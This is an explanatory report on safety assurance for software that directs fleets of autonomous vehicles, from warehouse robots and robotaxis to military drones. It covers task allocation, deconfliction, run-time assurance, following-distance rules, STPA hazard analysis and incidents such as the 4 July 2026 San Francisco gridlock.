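# Safety assurance for AI systems that direct fleets of autonomous vehicles in transport and defence

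## What a fleet orchestrator is and how it directs vehicles

A fleet orchestrator is software that assigns tasks, routes, timing or limits to many autonomous vehicles at once. Companies and armed forces use it to run robotaxis, warehouse robots, driverless mining trucks, drones and uncrewed boats, under names such as dispatch, fleet control, fleet management and mission planning. An orchestrator normally does not steer, brake or spot obstacles. Each vehicle does this with its on-board automation, the software that perceives the vehicle's surroundings and controls its motion.

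Amazon's warehouses use both fleet-level and single-robot software. Its DeepFleet models, presented in 2025, deal with robot traffic across a whole floor. Its FAR-1 model, which runs on about 500 robots, helps a single robot interpret a scene and work out how to act, according to Infobae's *Amazon presentó FAR-1, una IA para robots* (2026). The two kinds of software can fail separately. An orchestrator can still send a vehicle with excellent perception to the wrong place, or send a hundred such vehicles to the same street.

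In military use, the word "orchestrator" also covers the link to the human commander. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, in *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), describes an orchestrator as a layer that turns a commander's intent into machine execution.

### One order from start to finish

Suppose a customer buys a kettle, and the shelf that holds it has to reach a packing station. The orchestrator receives this goal from another computer system or a person. It picks a robot for the job (task allocation), finds a path over a map of the floor (routing), and adjusts the timing so that no two robots need the same spot at the same time (deconfliction). It then sends the plan to the robot, whose on-board automation drives the path, lifts the shelf and reports its progress. The orchestrator uses these reports to replan. A robotaxi trip involves the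 same layers, with a passenger in place of the shelf.

The German car industry's association, VDA, publishes a message specification, VDA 5050, so that one fleet control can direct warehouse and factory robots from different manufacturers. In the current version, *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026), an order is a chain of points and the stretches between them. The "base" is the part of the order that the robot may drive now, and the "horizon" is the part that the fleet control plans next but has not yet released. If no extension to the base arrives, the robot must stop at the last released point.

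The fleet control cannot change the base, the released part of the route, after sending it. Wireless messages can get lost, so the fleet control has to plan as though the robot had already driven every released metre. It can send a cancel command, but VDA treats that as unreliable for the same reason. If the link breaks, the robot keeps its order and drives on to the last released point. A longer base therefore makes driving smoother but lets the robot travel further on an instruction that may be out of date.

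The robot reports back whenever something relevant changes, such as when it passes a point, picks up a load or detects an error, and at least every 30 seconds. It also rejects some orders, for instance when the starting point is out of range or the order includes an action it cannot perform. These checks catch malformed or impossible orders, but they do not catch an unwise order that the robot can carry out. VDA states that its document "shall not be regarded or applied as a safety standard". The document also leaves out traffic logic and cybersecurity.

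### Which vehicle takes which job

Task allocation has a standard mathematical form, the assignment problem. Let cᵢⱼ be the cost of sending vehicle i to job j, and let xᵢⱼ equal 1 if the plan sends it there and 0 if not. The orchestrator looks for the plan that minimises

Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ

under the condition that every vehicle gets one job and every job gets one vehicle. Here is a small case, with costs in minutes of travel:

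| | Job 1 | Job 2 | Job 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle A | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Vehicle B | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| Vehicle C | 7 | 5 | 4 |

The best plan sends A to job 2, B to job 1 and C to job 3, for a total of 4 + 3 + 4 = 11 minutes. A simpler "greedy" rule picks the shortest trip in the table, crosses out that vehicle and that job, and repeats. It sends A to job 1 (2 minutes) and C to job 3 (4 minutes), which leaves B with job 2 (8 minutes), for a total of 14. The best plan is faster because it gives A's nearest job to B, which can do it almost as fast and has no other good option.

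Aziz, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Robot Task Allocation*, point to an earlier paper that wrongly assumed the pairing with the shortest trip always belongs to some best plan. The greedy rule's total can exceed the best plan's by any amount. If B's trip to job 2 took 800 minutes instead of 8, the greedy total would be 806 minutes, while the best plan would still take 11.

The Hungarian algorithm, the standard exact method, finds the 11-minute plan without trying every combination. Every complete plan uses each row and each column once, so subtracting the same number of minutes from every entry in a row or column shortens every plan by that number. In this example, the algorithm subtracts 2 from A's row, 3 from B's, 4 from C's, and then 1 from the column for job 2, which makes 10 minutes in all. A and B now each have their only zero at job 1, and they can't both take it. Subtracting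 1 more from both their rows and adding 1 back to the column for job 1 leaves the pairings A–2, B–1 and C–3 all at zero. The net amount subtracted is now 11 minutes and no entry is negative, so no plan can take less than 11 minutes.

The number of possible plans rises from six with three vehicles to about 2.4 billion billion with twenty, but the number of steps the Hungarian algorithm needs grows only with the cube of the fleet's size. The problem is harder when each job needs three or more robots and the budget is limited. Aziz and colleagues prove that finding the plan that completes the most jobs is then NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. Real fleets must also charge batteries and meet deadlines. *Task Allocation in Mobile Robot Fleets* (2025) reviews exact methods that include such constraints, as well as faster approximate methods.

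The mathematics does not determine what goes in the table. If the table contains only travel times, the best plan is the fastest one, and a route past a school at closing time ranks the same as any other route that takes as long.

### Keeping vehicles apart

Deconfliction usually works by reservation. The orchestrator divides the road network into segments, or the airspace into blocks, and each vehicle's plan books the ones it needs for a time slot. Two bookings conflict if they are for the same segment or block and each begins before the other ends. Suppose vehicle A has booked a narrow bridge from 10:00:00 to 10:00:20, and vehicle B would arrive at 10:00:12. With a safety margin of five seconds, B's earliest slot starts at 10:00:25. The planner can delay B by 13 seconds or reroute it.

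A poorly designed booking system can also cause deadlocks. If vehicle A holds one segment and needs the next, while vehicle B holds that next segment and needs A's, neither can move. VDA lists detecting and resolving such deadlocks among the minimum functions of a fleet control.

In VDA 5050, a robot must request permission to enter certain zones, and the fleet control can set a time when that permission expires. If it expires while the robot is inside, the robot stops, continues or leaves, depending on how the operator has set up the zone. If the fleet control withdraws permission early, it must assume that the robot still has permission until the robot confirms the withdrawal. This rule is sensible for an unreliable link because it prevents the fleet control from treating a space as free when the robot may not have received the message.

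However, reservations bind only the vehicles that take part. Pedestrians and human drivers don't make reservations, so on a public road the on-board automation still has to avoid collisions by itself.

### Where the decisions are made

In a central design, one program holds the map, the job list and the position of every vehicle. *DeepFleet* (2025), in which Amazon's roboticists present their models, describes this design on the company's warehouse floors, where a centralised coordinator issues the tasks. Because such a program has the whole cost table, it can find the 11-minute plan. The drawback is that a crashed server or a wrong map can affect every vehicle. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault makes many vehicles fail together.

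In a distributed design, the vehicles exchange messages and decide among themselves which vehicle takes which task. *A Distributed Version of the Hungarian Method for Multi-Robot Assignment* (2018) adapts the calculation above to this setting, and *Task Allocation in Mobile Robot Fleets* describes a system in which each robot selects its own best task and communicates with the others. The loss of a single computer cannot halt such a fleet, which matters to armed forces that expect jamming. But vehicles with different information can arrive at different plans, and an inspector cannot find the whole plan in one place.

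Many fleets mix the two. Under VDA 5050, the central system can assign destinations and define zones, while freely navigating robots plan their own paths except in zones where they need permission to change course. Military drones are less distributed than the word "swarm" suggests. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a commentary from a London defence think-tank, argues that the accurate term for current technology is single-operator, multi-platform operation, in which one person directs many vehicles through software. Groups of drones that react collectively to new situations remain mostly an ambition.

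Fleets also differ in how much authority the orchestrator has over each vehicle. An orchestrator with little authority only sets goals, so a robotaxi gets an address and works out the streets and lanes itself. One with more authority sets routes. VDA 5050 requires a robot that receives an exact trajectory to follow it, even if the robot could have planned its own. An orchestrator with the most authority can also override a vehicle's motion by pausing or cancelling a job already under way. The robot's own controller still carries out the stop, and a robot that follows fixed lines may continue to the next point before it halts. Greater authority increases the damage that one bad command can do, but it also lets the orchestrator help more, for example by clearing a street for a fire engine.

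### Where AI comes in

The oldest approach to fleet orchestration is optimisation, of the kind worked through above. The robotaxi company Waymo had 3,000 vehicles and provided over 400,000 rides a week in February 2026, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). That requires matching about forty rides a minute with cars, on average. Mines pose a similar problem on private roads. In the Pilbara region of Western Australia, Rio Tinto runs driverless haul trucks under a central system that directs them between loading and dumping points.

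Learned traffic prediction is newer, and Amazon's DeepFleet is the best-documented case. Amazon explains that a trained model can quickly predict how traffic will develop, while simulating a couple of thousand robots faster than real time takes too much computing power. Simulation is possible in principle, because Amazon knows exactly which algorithms its robots run. The researchers trained four models on records of robot movements and tested their 60-second forecasts on seven days of data from seven floors that they had kept out of training.

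The best model overall processed one robot at a time, together with its 30 nearest neighbours. Its error on the share of time that robots lose to congestion was 3.4%, compared with 187% for a model nine times as large that processed the whole floor as an image. These forecasts simulated traffic by applying a simple rule to the predicted moves. Each robot reserves the spots it needs and waits if another robot already holds one.

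It is less clear how far DeepFleet directs robots today. In June 2025 Amazon announced that it would coordinate the fleet and cut travel time by 10%. Amazon's research article that August says DeepFleet already helps assign tasks and route robots, but ends by describing congestion prediction as the initial use and task assignment as a longer-term goal. The paper *DeepFleet* likewise presents warehouse applications as work in progress. The published tests cover only forecasting, and Amazon gave the 10% figure without describing how it measured it. Whether DeepFleet forecasts movement or directs it matters for safety, because a bad forecast only causes delays as long as a reservation rule still controls when robots can move.

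The newest planners are large language models that turn a spoken or written order into tasks for vehicles. The Pentagon's programme and the start-up Scout AI's Fury system both aim to do this. Amazon's next Proteus warehouse robot, due in Europe in the first half of 2027, also takes conversational instructions and works out priority, route and timing, according to The Standard's *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push*. That would move some of the orchestrator's work into the robot itself.

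Armed forces have fewer fleet orchestrators in regular service than the publicity implies. The closest to a large deployed example is Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb of 2025, in which 117 partly autonomous drones struck Russian bombers with the help of autopilot software and machine vision. RUSI calls the attack "swarm-like" and notes that Ukraine has not used real swarms on any meaningful scale. Ukrainian commanders at all levels do exchange data through shared digital infrastructure, including the DELTA system. RUSI's *Swarming Software's Defence Industrial Implications* describes a growing market for control software that is separate from the vehicles, with Auterion and Shield AI among the suppliers. One such product can direct drones and boats from several manufacturers.

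### People at a distance, and the limits of a vehicle

Most driverless fleets also rely on remote staff, and the terms for what they do are easy to confuse. In remote assistance, a person answers a vehicle's question or gives it advice while the vehicle keeps driving itself. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a construction site where an unusual row of cones indicates a shifted or closed lane. The remote assistant looks at the camera feeds and a 3D picture of the scene, then replies. In remote driving, a person steers, brakes or accelerates the vehicle. A remote supervisor watches several vehicles and can step in.

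Companies differ in how much control they give remote staff. Tesla lets its staff drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, 2026). The trucking company Aurora has ruled out remote driving by design (Interiano, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, 2026). Waymo stresses that its cars can reject a remote assistant's advice, but that safeguard has failed at least once. Markey's office cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote assistant gave the car wrong information.

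Every automated vehicle has an operational design domain, the conditions (places, weather, speeds) in which its makers designed it to work. An orchestrator can keep vehicles within that domain, for instance by routing them away from a flooded district, or take them outside it by assigning a single unsuitable destination. When a vehicle cannot continue, it performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as pulling over or stopping, to reach a safer state by itself. An Aurora truck that gets no answer from its remote assistants should pull safely off the freeway. Waymo told California's regulator that a car requesting confirmation at a junction with dead traffic lights waits until someone replies. Waiting is cautious for one car, but may not be when many cars do it at many junctions.

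A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For a mine, the main claim might be that haul trucks will not collide. The supporting argument would be that the reservation system keeps them apart and that on-board braking prevents collisions if that system fails, with tests and operating records as evidence for both. Because the argument depends on the stated use, a safety case for a fenced mine does not carry over to a city.

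People disagree about what would make an orchestrator safe enough to use. Some engineers want every vehicle to stay safe whatever the orchestrator commands. They would use run-time assurance, in which a simple, well-verified monitor overrides a complex controller when the controller is about to break a safety limit. Others reply that a fleet can do harm even when each vehicle behaves correctly, so the orchestrator needs its own safety case. Defence ministries rely on a responsible commander, legal review and staged trials. Others believe an orchestrator should never make certain decisions, above all the decision to kill a person, however well it performs.

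## The case for making every vehicle safe whatever the orchestrator commands

On this view, the on-board automation treats the orchestrator's orders as requests, checking each one and refusing any that would endanger the vehicle or the people near it. If the check works, nobody has to prove that the orchestrator is free of faults, because a wrong order may waste time but cannot cause a crash. This approach is attractive because orchestrators are large, their operators update them often, and some now contain learned models whose behaviour is hard to predict.

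Robotaxi developers describe their remote assistance in much the same way. Waymo writes that its driving software is "in control of the vehicle at all times", including while it waits for a remote assistant's answer. Communication delay leaves Waymo little choice. The company reports a median delay of about 150 milliseconds each way between a car and its American centres, so a car moving at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) travels six metres between sending a question and receiving the answer, even if the assistant responds instantly.

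All seven developers that the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey questioned in 2026 said their cars would ignore dangerous advice. One of them, Zoox, wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". The companies were describing advice from people, but a car could apply the same check to an order from fleet software.

The case of the Waymo car that passed a stopped school bus on wrong advice suggests that such a check is weak when a car has asked for help. A car asks because its own software cannot interpret the scene, so it may have little basis for rejecting the answer. In the statements that Markey's office quotes, neither Zoox nor Waymo explains how a car would recognise bad advice. Engineers who work on run-time assurance explain more exactly how a vehicle could do this.

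### A simple controller behind a complex one

Their best-known design is the Simplex architecture, from the 1990s. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a program that sorts a list. A fast sorting program may be too complicated to prove correct, but it is easy to prove the correctness of a slow one and of a check that the finished list is in order. The computer therefore runs the fast program, checks the result, and uses the slow program if the result is wrong or late.

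A Simplex vehicle has a complex controller, which performs well but which nobody can fully verify, and a simple controller, which engineers have verified and which may do no more than brake in a straight line. Under the switching rule, a monitor predicts the state that each command would lead to before the vehicle executes it. If the simple controller could still keep the vehicle safe from that state, the vehicle executes the command. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over. The monitor can apply this test without determining whether the command is correct, which may be impossible.

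*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial by US Air Force and university engineers, uses a car heading for a wall to show what the monitor calculates. A car two feet from the wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. A car that brakes at b metres per second squared needs v²/(2b) metres to stop from speed v. At b = 6 and v = 25 m/s, that is 52 metres. If an orchestrator orders the car to hold 25 m/s all the way to the wall, the car can obey until it is 52 metres away (in practice a little more, to allow for delays), when the monitor overrides the order and brakes.

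The calculation does not depend on how the order came about, so the guarantee holds for any complex controller, including a human one. In May 2016, for example, a student F-16 pilot passed out in a turn over Arizona, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet. An automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. In a fleet, the same independence lets engineers replace the orchestrator's software without verifying every vehicle's monitor again. Hobbs and colleagues caution that the guarantee lapses if the real vehicle behaves too differently from the model in the monitor, and that run-time assurance does not remove the need for some confidence in the complex controller.

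It also restricts the complex controller to situations from which the simple one can recover. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose advanced flight controls should stay within the range that an older, simpler set derived from the 747 can handle. Researchers are trying to widen that range. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) recalculate the safe region as conditions change and switch between several simple controllers. Their design kept mobile robots safe when the researchers injected faults. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) check the backup controller's plan during operation rather than requiring the controller to be verified in advance. They prove that the design is safe and apply it to teams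 of robots and groups of F-16s whose controllers sometimes issue unsafe commands.

A harder problem is that the monitor has to detect hazards reliably. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) warns that deciding when to switch can involve so much uncertainty that the monitoring scheme becomes at least as hard to assure as the function it guards. The F-16's system has to avoid the ground, which is stationary, but a robotaxi's monitor has to detect a child between parked cars. That requires the same kind of perception software that made the car hard to verify.

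### The aviation practice, step by step

ASTM, a standards organisation, has turned run-time assurance into a written practice for aircraft, F3269. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) presents it as an alternative to design-time assurance, in which a manufacturer shows before flight that each piece of software works as specified. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, a paper from the group that revised the practice, describe how it works in flight:

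1. An input manager checks incoming data for consistency and passes on only what the other safety components can rely on.
2. A safety monitor continuously compares the behaviour of the aircraft, or of the complex function itself, with limits that the designers set in advance.
3. If the behaviour crosses a trigger threshold, the monitor selects a recovery function and a switch gives that function control.
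4. The recovery function returns the aircraft to a safe state or keeps it in one. The complex function may get control back later, but the designers have to prevent rapid flipping between the two.

The monitor and the recovery function must meet the assurance level that the complex function would otherwise have needed. This is the strictest level if a mistake by the complex function could destroy the aircraft.

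Designers must also ensure that every condition in which the complex function will operate is covered by a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that works. If either is missing for a condition, they must develop it or forbid operation in that condition. A drone whose only recovery is to descend on the spot, for example, should not fly over a crowd. The German Aerospace Center applied this thinking to a design for a cargo drone that flies over empty land. If the drone crosses a virtual boundary, the safety system ends the flight before the drone can reach a populated area.

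F3269 extends naturally to a fleet, with the orchestrator as the complex function and the safety components on board each vehicle. But ASTM wrote it with uncrewed aircraft in mind, so a robotaxi company that followed it would be borrowing from another industry.

### How close one car may follow another

For roads, the car-technology company Mobileye has proposed a set of rules that on-board software can check by arithmetic. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, call it Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. Its aim is that an automated car should never cause a crash. It cannot rule out every crash, because a car boxed in on a motorway has no way to stop its neighbours from hitting it. The rule for following another car sets a minimum distance:

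d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + ρ a)²/(2 b_min) − v_f²/(2 b_max)

- d is the gap between the front of the rear car and the back of the front car.
- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- ρ (rho) is the response time, from the moment the front car brakes until the rear car does.
- a is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time.
- b_min is the weakest braking the rear car will then apply.
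- b_max is the hardest braking it expects from the front car.

The formula covers a bad case in which the rear car is still speeding up when the front car brakes hard. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it responds, the third gives its braking distance, and the last subtracts the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s, with a = 2, b_min = 6 and b_max = 8 m/s². Suppose also that a car responds in 0.5 seconds using its own sensors, and in 0.1 seconds using a braking signal shared by radio.

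| | Own sensors, ρ = 0.5 s | Shared signal, ρ = 0.1 s |
|---|---|---|
| Rear car before it responds | 10.25 m | 2.01 m |
| Rear car while braking | 36.75 m | 34.00 m |
| Front car while braking | −25.00 m | −25.00 m |
| Minimum gap | 22 m | 11 m |

The signal halves the gap from 22 metres to 11. With cars five metres long, one lane could then carry about 4,500 cars an hour instead of 2,700, so a fleet operator has good reason to want it. But if the link fails, the rear car's response time immediately returns to 0.5 seconds and it needs 22 metres again. If the front car then brakes at 8 m/s² while the rear car is still 11 metres behind, the rear car hits it about two seconds later, at a closing speed of roughly 29 km/h.

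If the front car keeps its speed, half a second of firm braking slows the rear car enough for the gap it has. But the rear car first has to notice that the link is dead. If cars send a signal only when they brake, it cannot tell a dead link from a working one until the front car brakes, so regular messages would help.

Lucas-Estañ, Coll-Perales and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of ADAS and V2X Penetration Rates on Cooperative Active Safety*, model the same dependence in a motorway simulation with human drivers. A warning shortens a driver's reaction time from 2.5 seconds to 0.75. If the message is lost and the car's own sensors have not detected the braking either, the reaction time stays at 2.5 seconds. Shared signals still prevented collisions, above all in pile-ups, where a car's sensors cannot see past the vehicle in front. A fleet can have that benefit without the danger if its cars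 keep the 22-metre gap and treat the signal as an extra, but it then gives up the added road capacity.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety suits the vehicle-first view because it needs no central plan. Each car works out a separate limit for each neighbour and obeys the strictest limit. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that does this never runs into the one ahead, provided the front car never brakes harder than b_max or drives backwards.

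The proof depends on numbers that somebody has to choose, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set them. If the rear car assumes that the front car could stop instantly, the minimum gap in the example rises from 22 to 47 metres, and traffic barely flows. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) points out that using one worst-case value for all roads would produce a car few people would want to use, because stopping on an icy hill takes so much more distance than on flat, dry tarmac. If ice cut the rear car's braking to 2 m/s² while the front car still had dry road, the gap would have to be about 96 metres. A sudden change in road conditions can also endanger cars that have all kept to the rules.

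### When an enemy cuts the link

Civilian fleets lose their connection by accident, but in war the enemy tries to cut it, probably when the fleet most needs instructions. A drone that depends on the orchestrator to keep it away from other drones or out of forbidden airspace loses that protection as soon as jamming starts. The military case for on-board safety is therefore stronger than the civilian one, and the most important limits have to be on the vehicle before it leaves.

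The requirement is also harder to satisfy. A car or a helicopter-type drone can usually stop, but Hobbs and colleagues note that a fixed-wing aircraft cannot, and suggest that it fly a safe circle as the backup. Over a battlefield, the aircraft may be easiest to shoot down while flying a predictable circle. An on-board boundary works without a radio link, but the drone must know its position, and an enemy that jams radio can jam satellite navigation too. The drone then needs another way to locate itself, such as cameras or motion sensors, and its monitor has to allow for larger position errors.

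### Orders that are safe to drive but wrong

A vehicle can also carry out a bad order without hitting anything. Tsai and Hariri (2026) tested this in a driving simulator in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*. They corrupted the high-level orders so that a car would skip a required checkpoint, enter a restricted area or use up its fuel allowance, and ran 108 such missions with each monitoring setup. The success rate was 44% both with no monitor and with a Simplex monitor that checked for collisions and road edges. The Simplex monitor detected none of the faulty orders.

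Tsai and Hariri then added a check that simulated each order a few steps ahead and rejected it if the mission could no longer succeed. Success rose to 73%, and the rate of restricted-area violations halved. The researchers ran this test in simulation with faults they had designed themselves, so the percentages are weak evidence about real fleets. The zero is more informative, because a monitor cannot enforce a limit it has not been given. Giving the vehicle more limits solves this problem only if they come from somewhere other than the orchestrator. If a car gets its map of closed streets from the same faulty server, its monitor will not stop it from driving into them.

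### When stopping is the danger

Most of these designs have the vehicle stop when in doubt. The main objection to the vehicle-first view is that stopping can also be dangerous. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, stress that a minimal risk manoeuvre leads to the least risky state available, which may still be unacceptable. The clearest case is a stop in a motorway lane, where a remote operator may then have to choose between leaving the car in fast traffic and moving it while it is faulty. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) goes further and does not class a manoeuvre as minimal risk if the vehicle performs it without analysing its surroundings.

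Stopping can also cause problems on slow streets. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of automated vehicles that stopped in bad places. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in San Francisco's North Beach, bunched together in the traffic lanes of narrow streets, and could not clear the road. In Austin in 2024, several cars pulled over in severe weather, as their makers intended, and partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp.

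In March 2026 a Waymo car blocked an ambulance crew on its way to a fatal shooting in Austin, and a police officer got into the car and drove it to a garage. According to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026), Waymo said the episode lasted under three minutes, which is a long time for someone who is bleeding. Tandon and colleagues' collection shows that such stops happen but not how often, because they looked for failures and did not count the stops that went well.

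Supporters of the vehicle-first view reply that these cars needed better minimal risk manoeuvres. Tandon and colleagues want cars to leave the lane before they stop, to recognise an emergency scene, and to follow a police officer's gestures or spoken instructions. Kröger and Brettin suggest that a damaged car could drive a little further to a better spot, and that a car should not drive where its only way of stopping would be unacceptable. The second suggestion amounts to applying ASTM's coverage rule to roads, and it could close some tunnels, bridges and motorways without shoulders to automated cars.

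The reply is convincing for a single car, but weaker when many cars stop together, as robotaxis did in Wuhan in March 2026. Kröger and Brettin restrict their analysis to private cars, and note that a road shoulder may not have room for several vehicles from a fleet. Suppose ten cars lose their connection near a lay-by that holds four. If each correctly picks the lay-by as the safest place within reach, six will find it full. The cars could agree on who goes where only if they still had a working link to each other. Otherwise someone has to limit beforehand how many cars enter the area, and no single car can make that decision.

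## The case for giving the orchestrator its own safety case

Only the orchestrator can limit how many vehicles enter an area, so some safety engineers want its operator to prove that such limits work. They argue that some hazards arise only from how vehicles interact. Even when each vehicle obeys its orders and its own safety rules, vehicles can block each other in a circle, crowd into one street, close an ambulance's route, or receive permission to use the same space at the same time.

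Philip Koopman, a professor emeritus at Carnegie Mellon University, bases his argument on scale. In *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning*, he expects every tenfold growth in fleet size to turn a new set of rare events into real problems. When a grass fire closed a road near San Francisco, a police officer had to get into a Waymo car that could not handle the situation and move it. Police could not do that for a large fleet. Koopman thinks operators should have foreseen such events, since the autonomous-vehicle safety standard UL 4600 has mentioned wildfires since 2020. He told Fortune (2025) that the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, when Waymo cars stopped at dead traffic lights, was a failure of operational management and apparently not of the cars' software.

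According to the Cyprus Mail, Koopman and Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, both want operators to meet extra permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size. Operators would have to show that they can cope with large-scale failures, and a safety case for the orchestrator would be one way to do so.

Evidence about single cars is not enough, as a rough calculation shows. If each car in a fleet of 3,000 got stuck on one day in 10,000, independently of the others, an average of 0.3 cars would get stuck per day, and thirty would practically never get stuck on the same evening. If thirty did, they would probably share a cause, such as a traffic jam, a phone network outage or a flaw in their common software.

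### The evening of 4 July 2026

More than 100,000 people came to San Francisco's waterfront that evening to watch fireworks launched from the Golden Gate Bridge. Dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in the Presidio, the park at the bridge's southern end, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026) reports that more than 30 of them blocked the show's only parking area for hours.

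Waymo confirmed that some of its cars ran out of battery but did not say how many, according to SFist's *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (2026). The tow trucks then got caught in the same traffic, and some removals took three to four hours, according to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*. A stationary robotaxi still uses power for its computers and cabin, so a long jam drains batteries. A car with an empty battery then blocks its lane, which lengthens the jam and delays the tow trucks. One car cannot break this loop by driving well, but an orchestrator could make it less likely by keeping cars with little charge out of the area and limiting how many go in.

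At one street corner, a disabled Waymo car left a line of other robotaxis waiting behind it. Human drivers slowly realised that the cars were not moving and overtook them one by one, according to a resident in SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026). Sam Gebler, president of the local firefighters' union, had described the same pattern at a public hearing in March, saying that "the rest turn into paperweights" if the first car in a line does not know what to do.

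Better on-board software would not have increased the capacity of the roads out of the park, though it might have solved the problem at that corner, as supporters of the vehicle-first view would point out. Suppose an exit road can clear 12 cars a minute and the orchestrator sends 20. After five minutes, 40 cars are waiting, even if every car drives perfectly and every trip made sense when the orchestrator assigned it.

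The robotaxis were only one cause of the jam. Waymo blamed extreme congestion and, in a statement to Gazetteer SF (*Take me Waymo, I’m home*), unplanned road closures. Uber, a competitor, wrote to the city to blame Waymo, but Uber's own figures show that two-thirds of its human drivers in the Presidio were moving at 10 miles per hour or less at 9 pm. Rafael Mandelman, president of the city's Board of Supervisors, called the stalled Waymos only one part of a "stew of bad things". How much they added to the delay is unknown. The mayor, Daniel Lurie, warned that the same stalled cars could have blocked fire engines and ambulances in a major emergency.

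The city had tried to manage the traffic that night with a geofence, a virtual boundary for the robotaxis. In October it went further and kept robotaxis out of much of the northern waterfront from 10 am to 6 pm for three days of Fleet Week, a naval festival. Uber, Lyft and ordinary taxis could still go in, according to CBS News' *San Francisco cracks down on where robotaxis can go during Fleet Week*. This is the strictest possible fleet-level limit, because it allows no robotaxis in the area. An operator that wants some allowed in needs a convincing argument that its fleet can handle the crowd.

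### Finding unsafe commands in advance

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a method for finding such hazards before they cause harm. She argues that accidents in complex systems often happen although no part has failed, because the parts interact in a way that nobody prevented. Her method is called System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA. The *STPA Handbook* (2018), which she wrote with John Thomas, sets out four steps:

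1. The analysts list the losses they want to prevent, such as a death, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as two vehicles in the same space or a blocked emergency route.
2. They draw the control structure, which shows who commands whom and what information comes back.
3. They take each command in turn and ask when it would be unsafe.
4. They work out how each unsafe command could come about, for example through a late message or a wrong position report.

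In the third step, the analysts check every command for four kinds of error. Here is how the check might look for the command "proceed through the junction", which an orchestrator could send to a driverless mining truck or a robotaxi:

| Kind of error | Example | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | Vehicles wait at a clear junction and nothing releases them | The queue blocks an ambulance |
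| Given when unsafe | Two vehicles on crossing paths get permission for the same moment | They collide |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The orchestrator releases a vehicle before the one ahead has left | The vehicle stops in the middle of the junction |
| Ends too soon or lasts too long | Permission expires when a vehicle is halfway across | The vehicle stops and blocks both roads |

The last row applies because this command is a permission that stays valid for a time, so its duration can be wrong.

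The same command can be safe or unsafe depending on the situation. A car's sensors may show that the way through a junction is clear, but not that the orchestrator has just sent forty other cars to the road beyond. The analysts therefore turn each unsafe command into a requirement, such as "do not release a vehicle unless the exit road has room for it". These requirements can become the claims in a safety case.

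The fourth step can uncover faults that testing each part alone would miss. Suppose a truck reports that it has cleared a junction as soon as its cab reaches the far side, while its trailer is still in the way. The orchestrator then releases the next truck, which hits the trailer. Both the truck's software and the orchestrator worked as specified, but their designers understood "cleared" differently.

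The analysis also reveals conflicts between requirements. Under VDA 5050, a robot's permission for a zone stands until the robot confirms that the permission has been withdrawn. This protects against collisions, but if the robot's radio fails inside the zone, the rule keeps all other robots out until someone intervenes. The operator has to decide how long the zone may stay closed and who may reopen it.

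STPA does not calculate how likely an accident is, and its results depend on the analysts' knowledge and imagination. A safety case built on it still needs tests and operating records to show that the orchestrator meets each requirement.

### The railway precedent

Railways have long required a separate safety proof for the central system. Under the European Train Control System, a train may move only within a movement authority, which is permission to run as far as a stated point at stated speeds. In the radio-based version, a control centre sends the authority to the train. The train's computer calculates where braking must begin for the train to stop at that point, and applies the brakes if the driver does not. An authority can carry a time limit. Depending on the railway's settings, the train can also brake automatically if it receives no message from the centre for too long.

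Before the centre grants an authority, a system called the interlocking checks that the points are locked in position, that the track is clear and that no other train has a conflicting route. Main-line railways in Europe generally require the interlocking to meet safety integrity level 4, the strictest of four levels. At this level, the European standard EN 50129 requires each safety function to have a rate of less than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours, or about 11,400 years of continuous operation.

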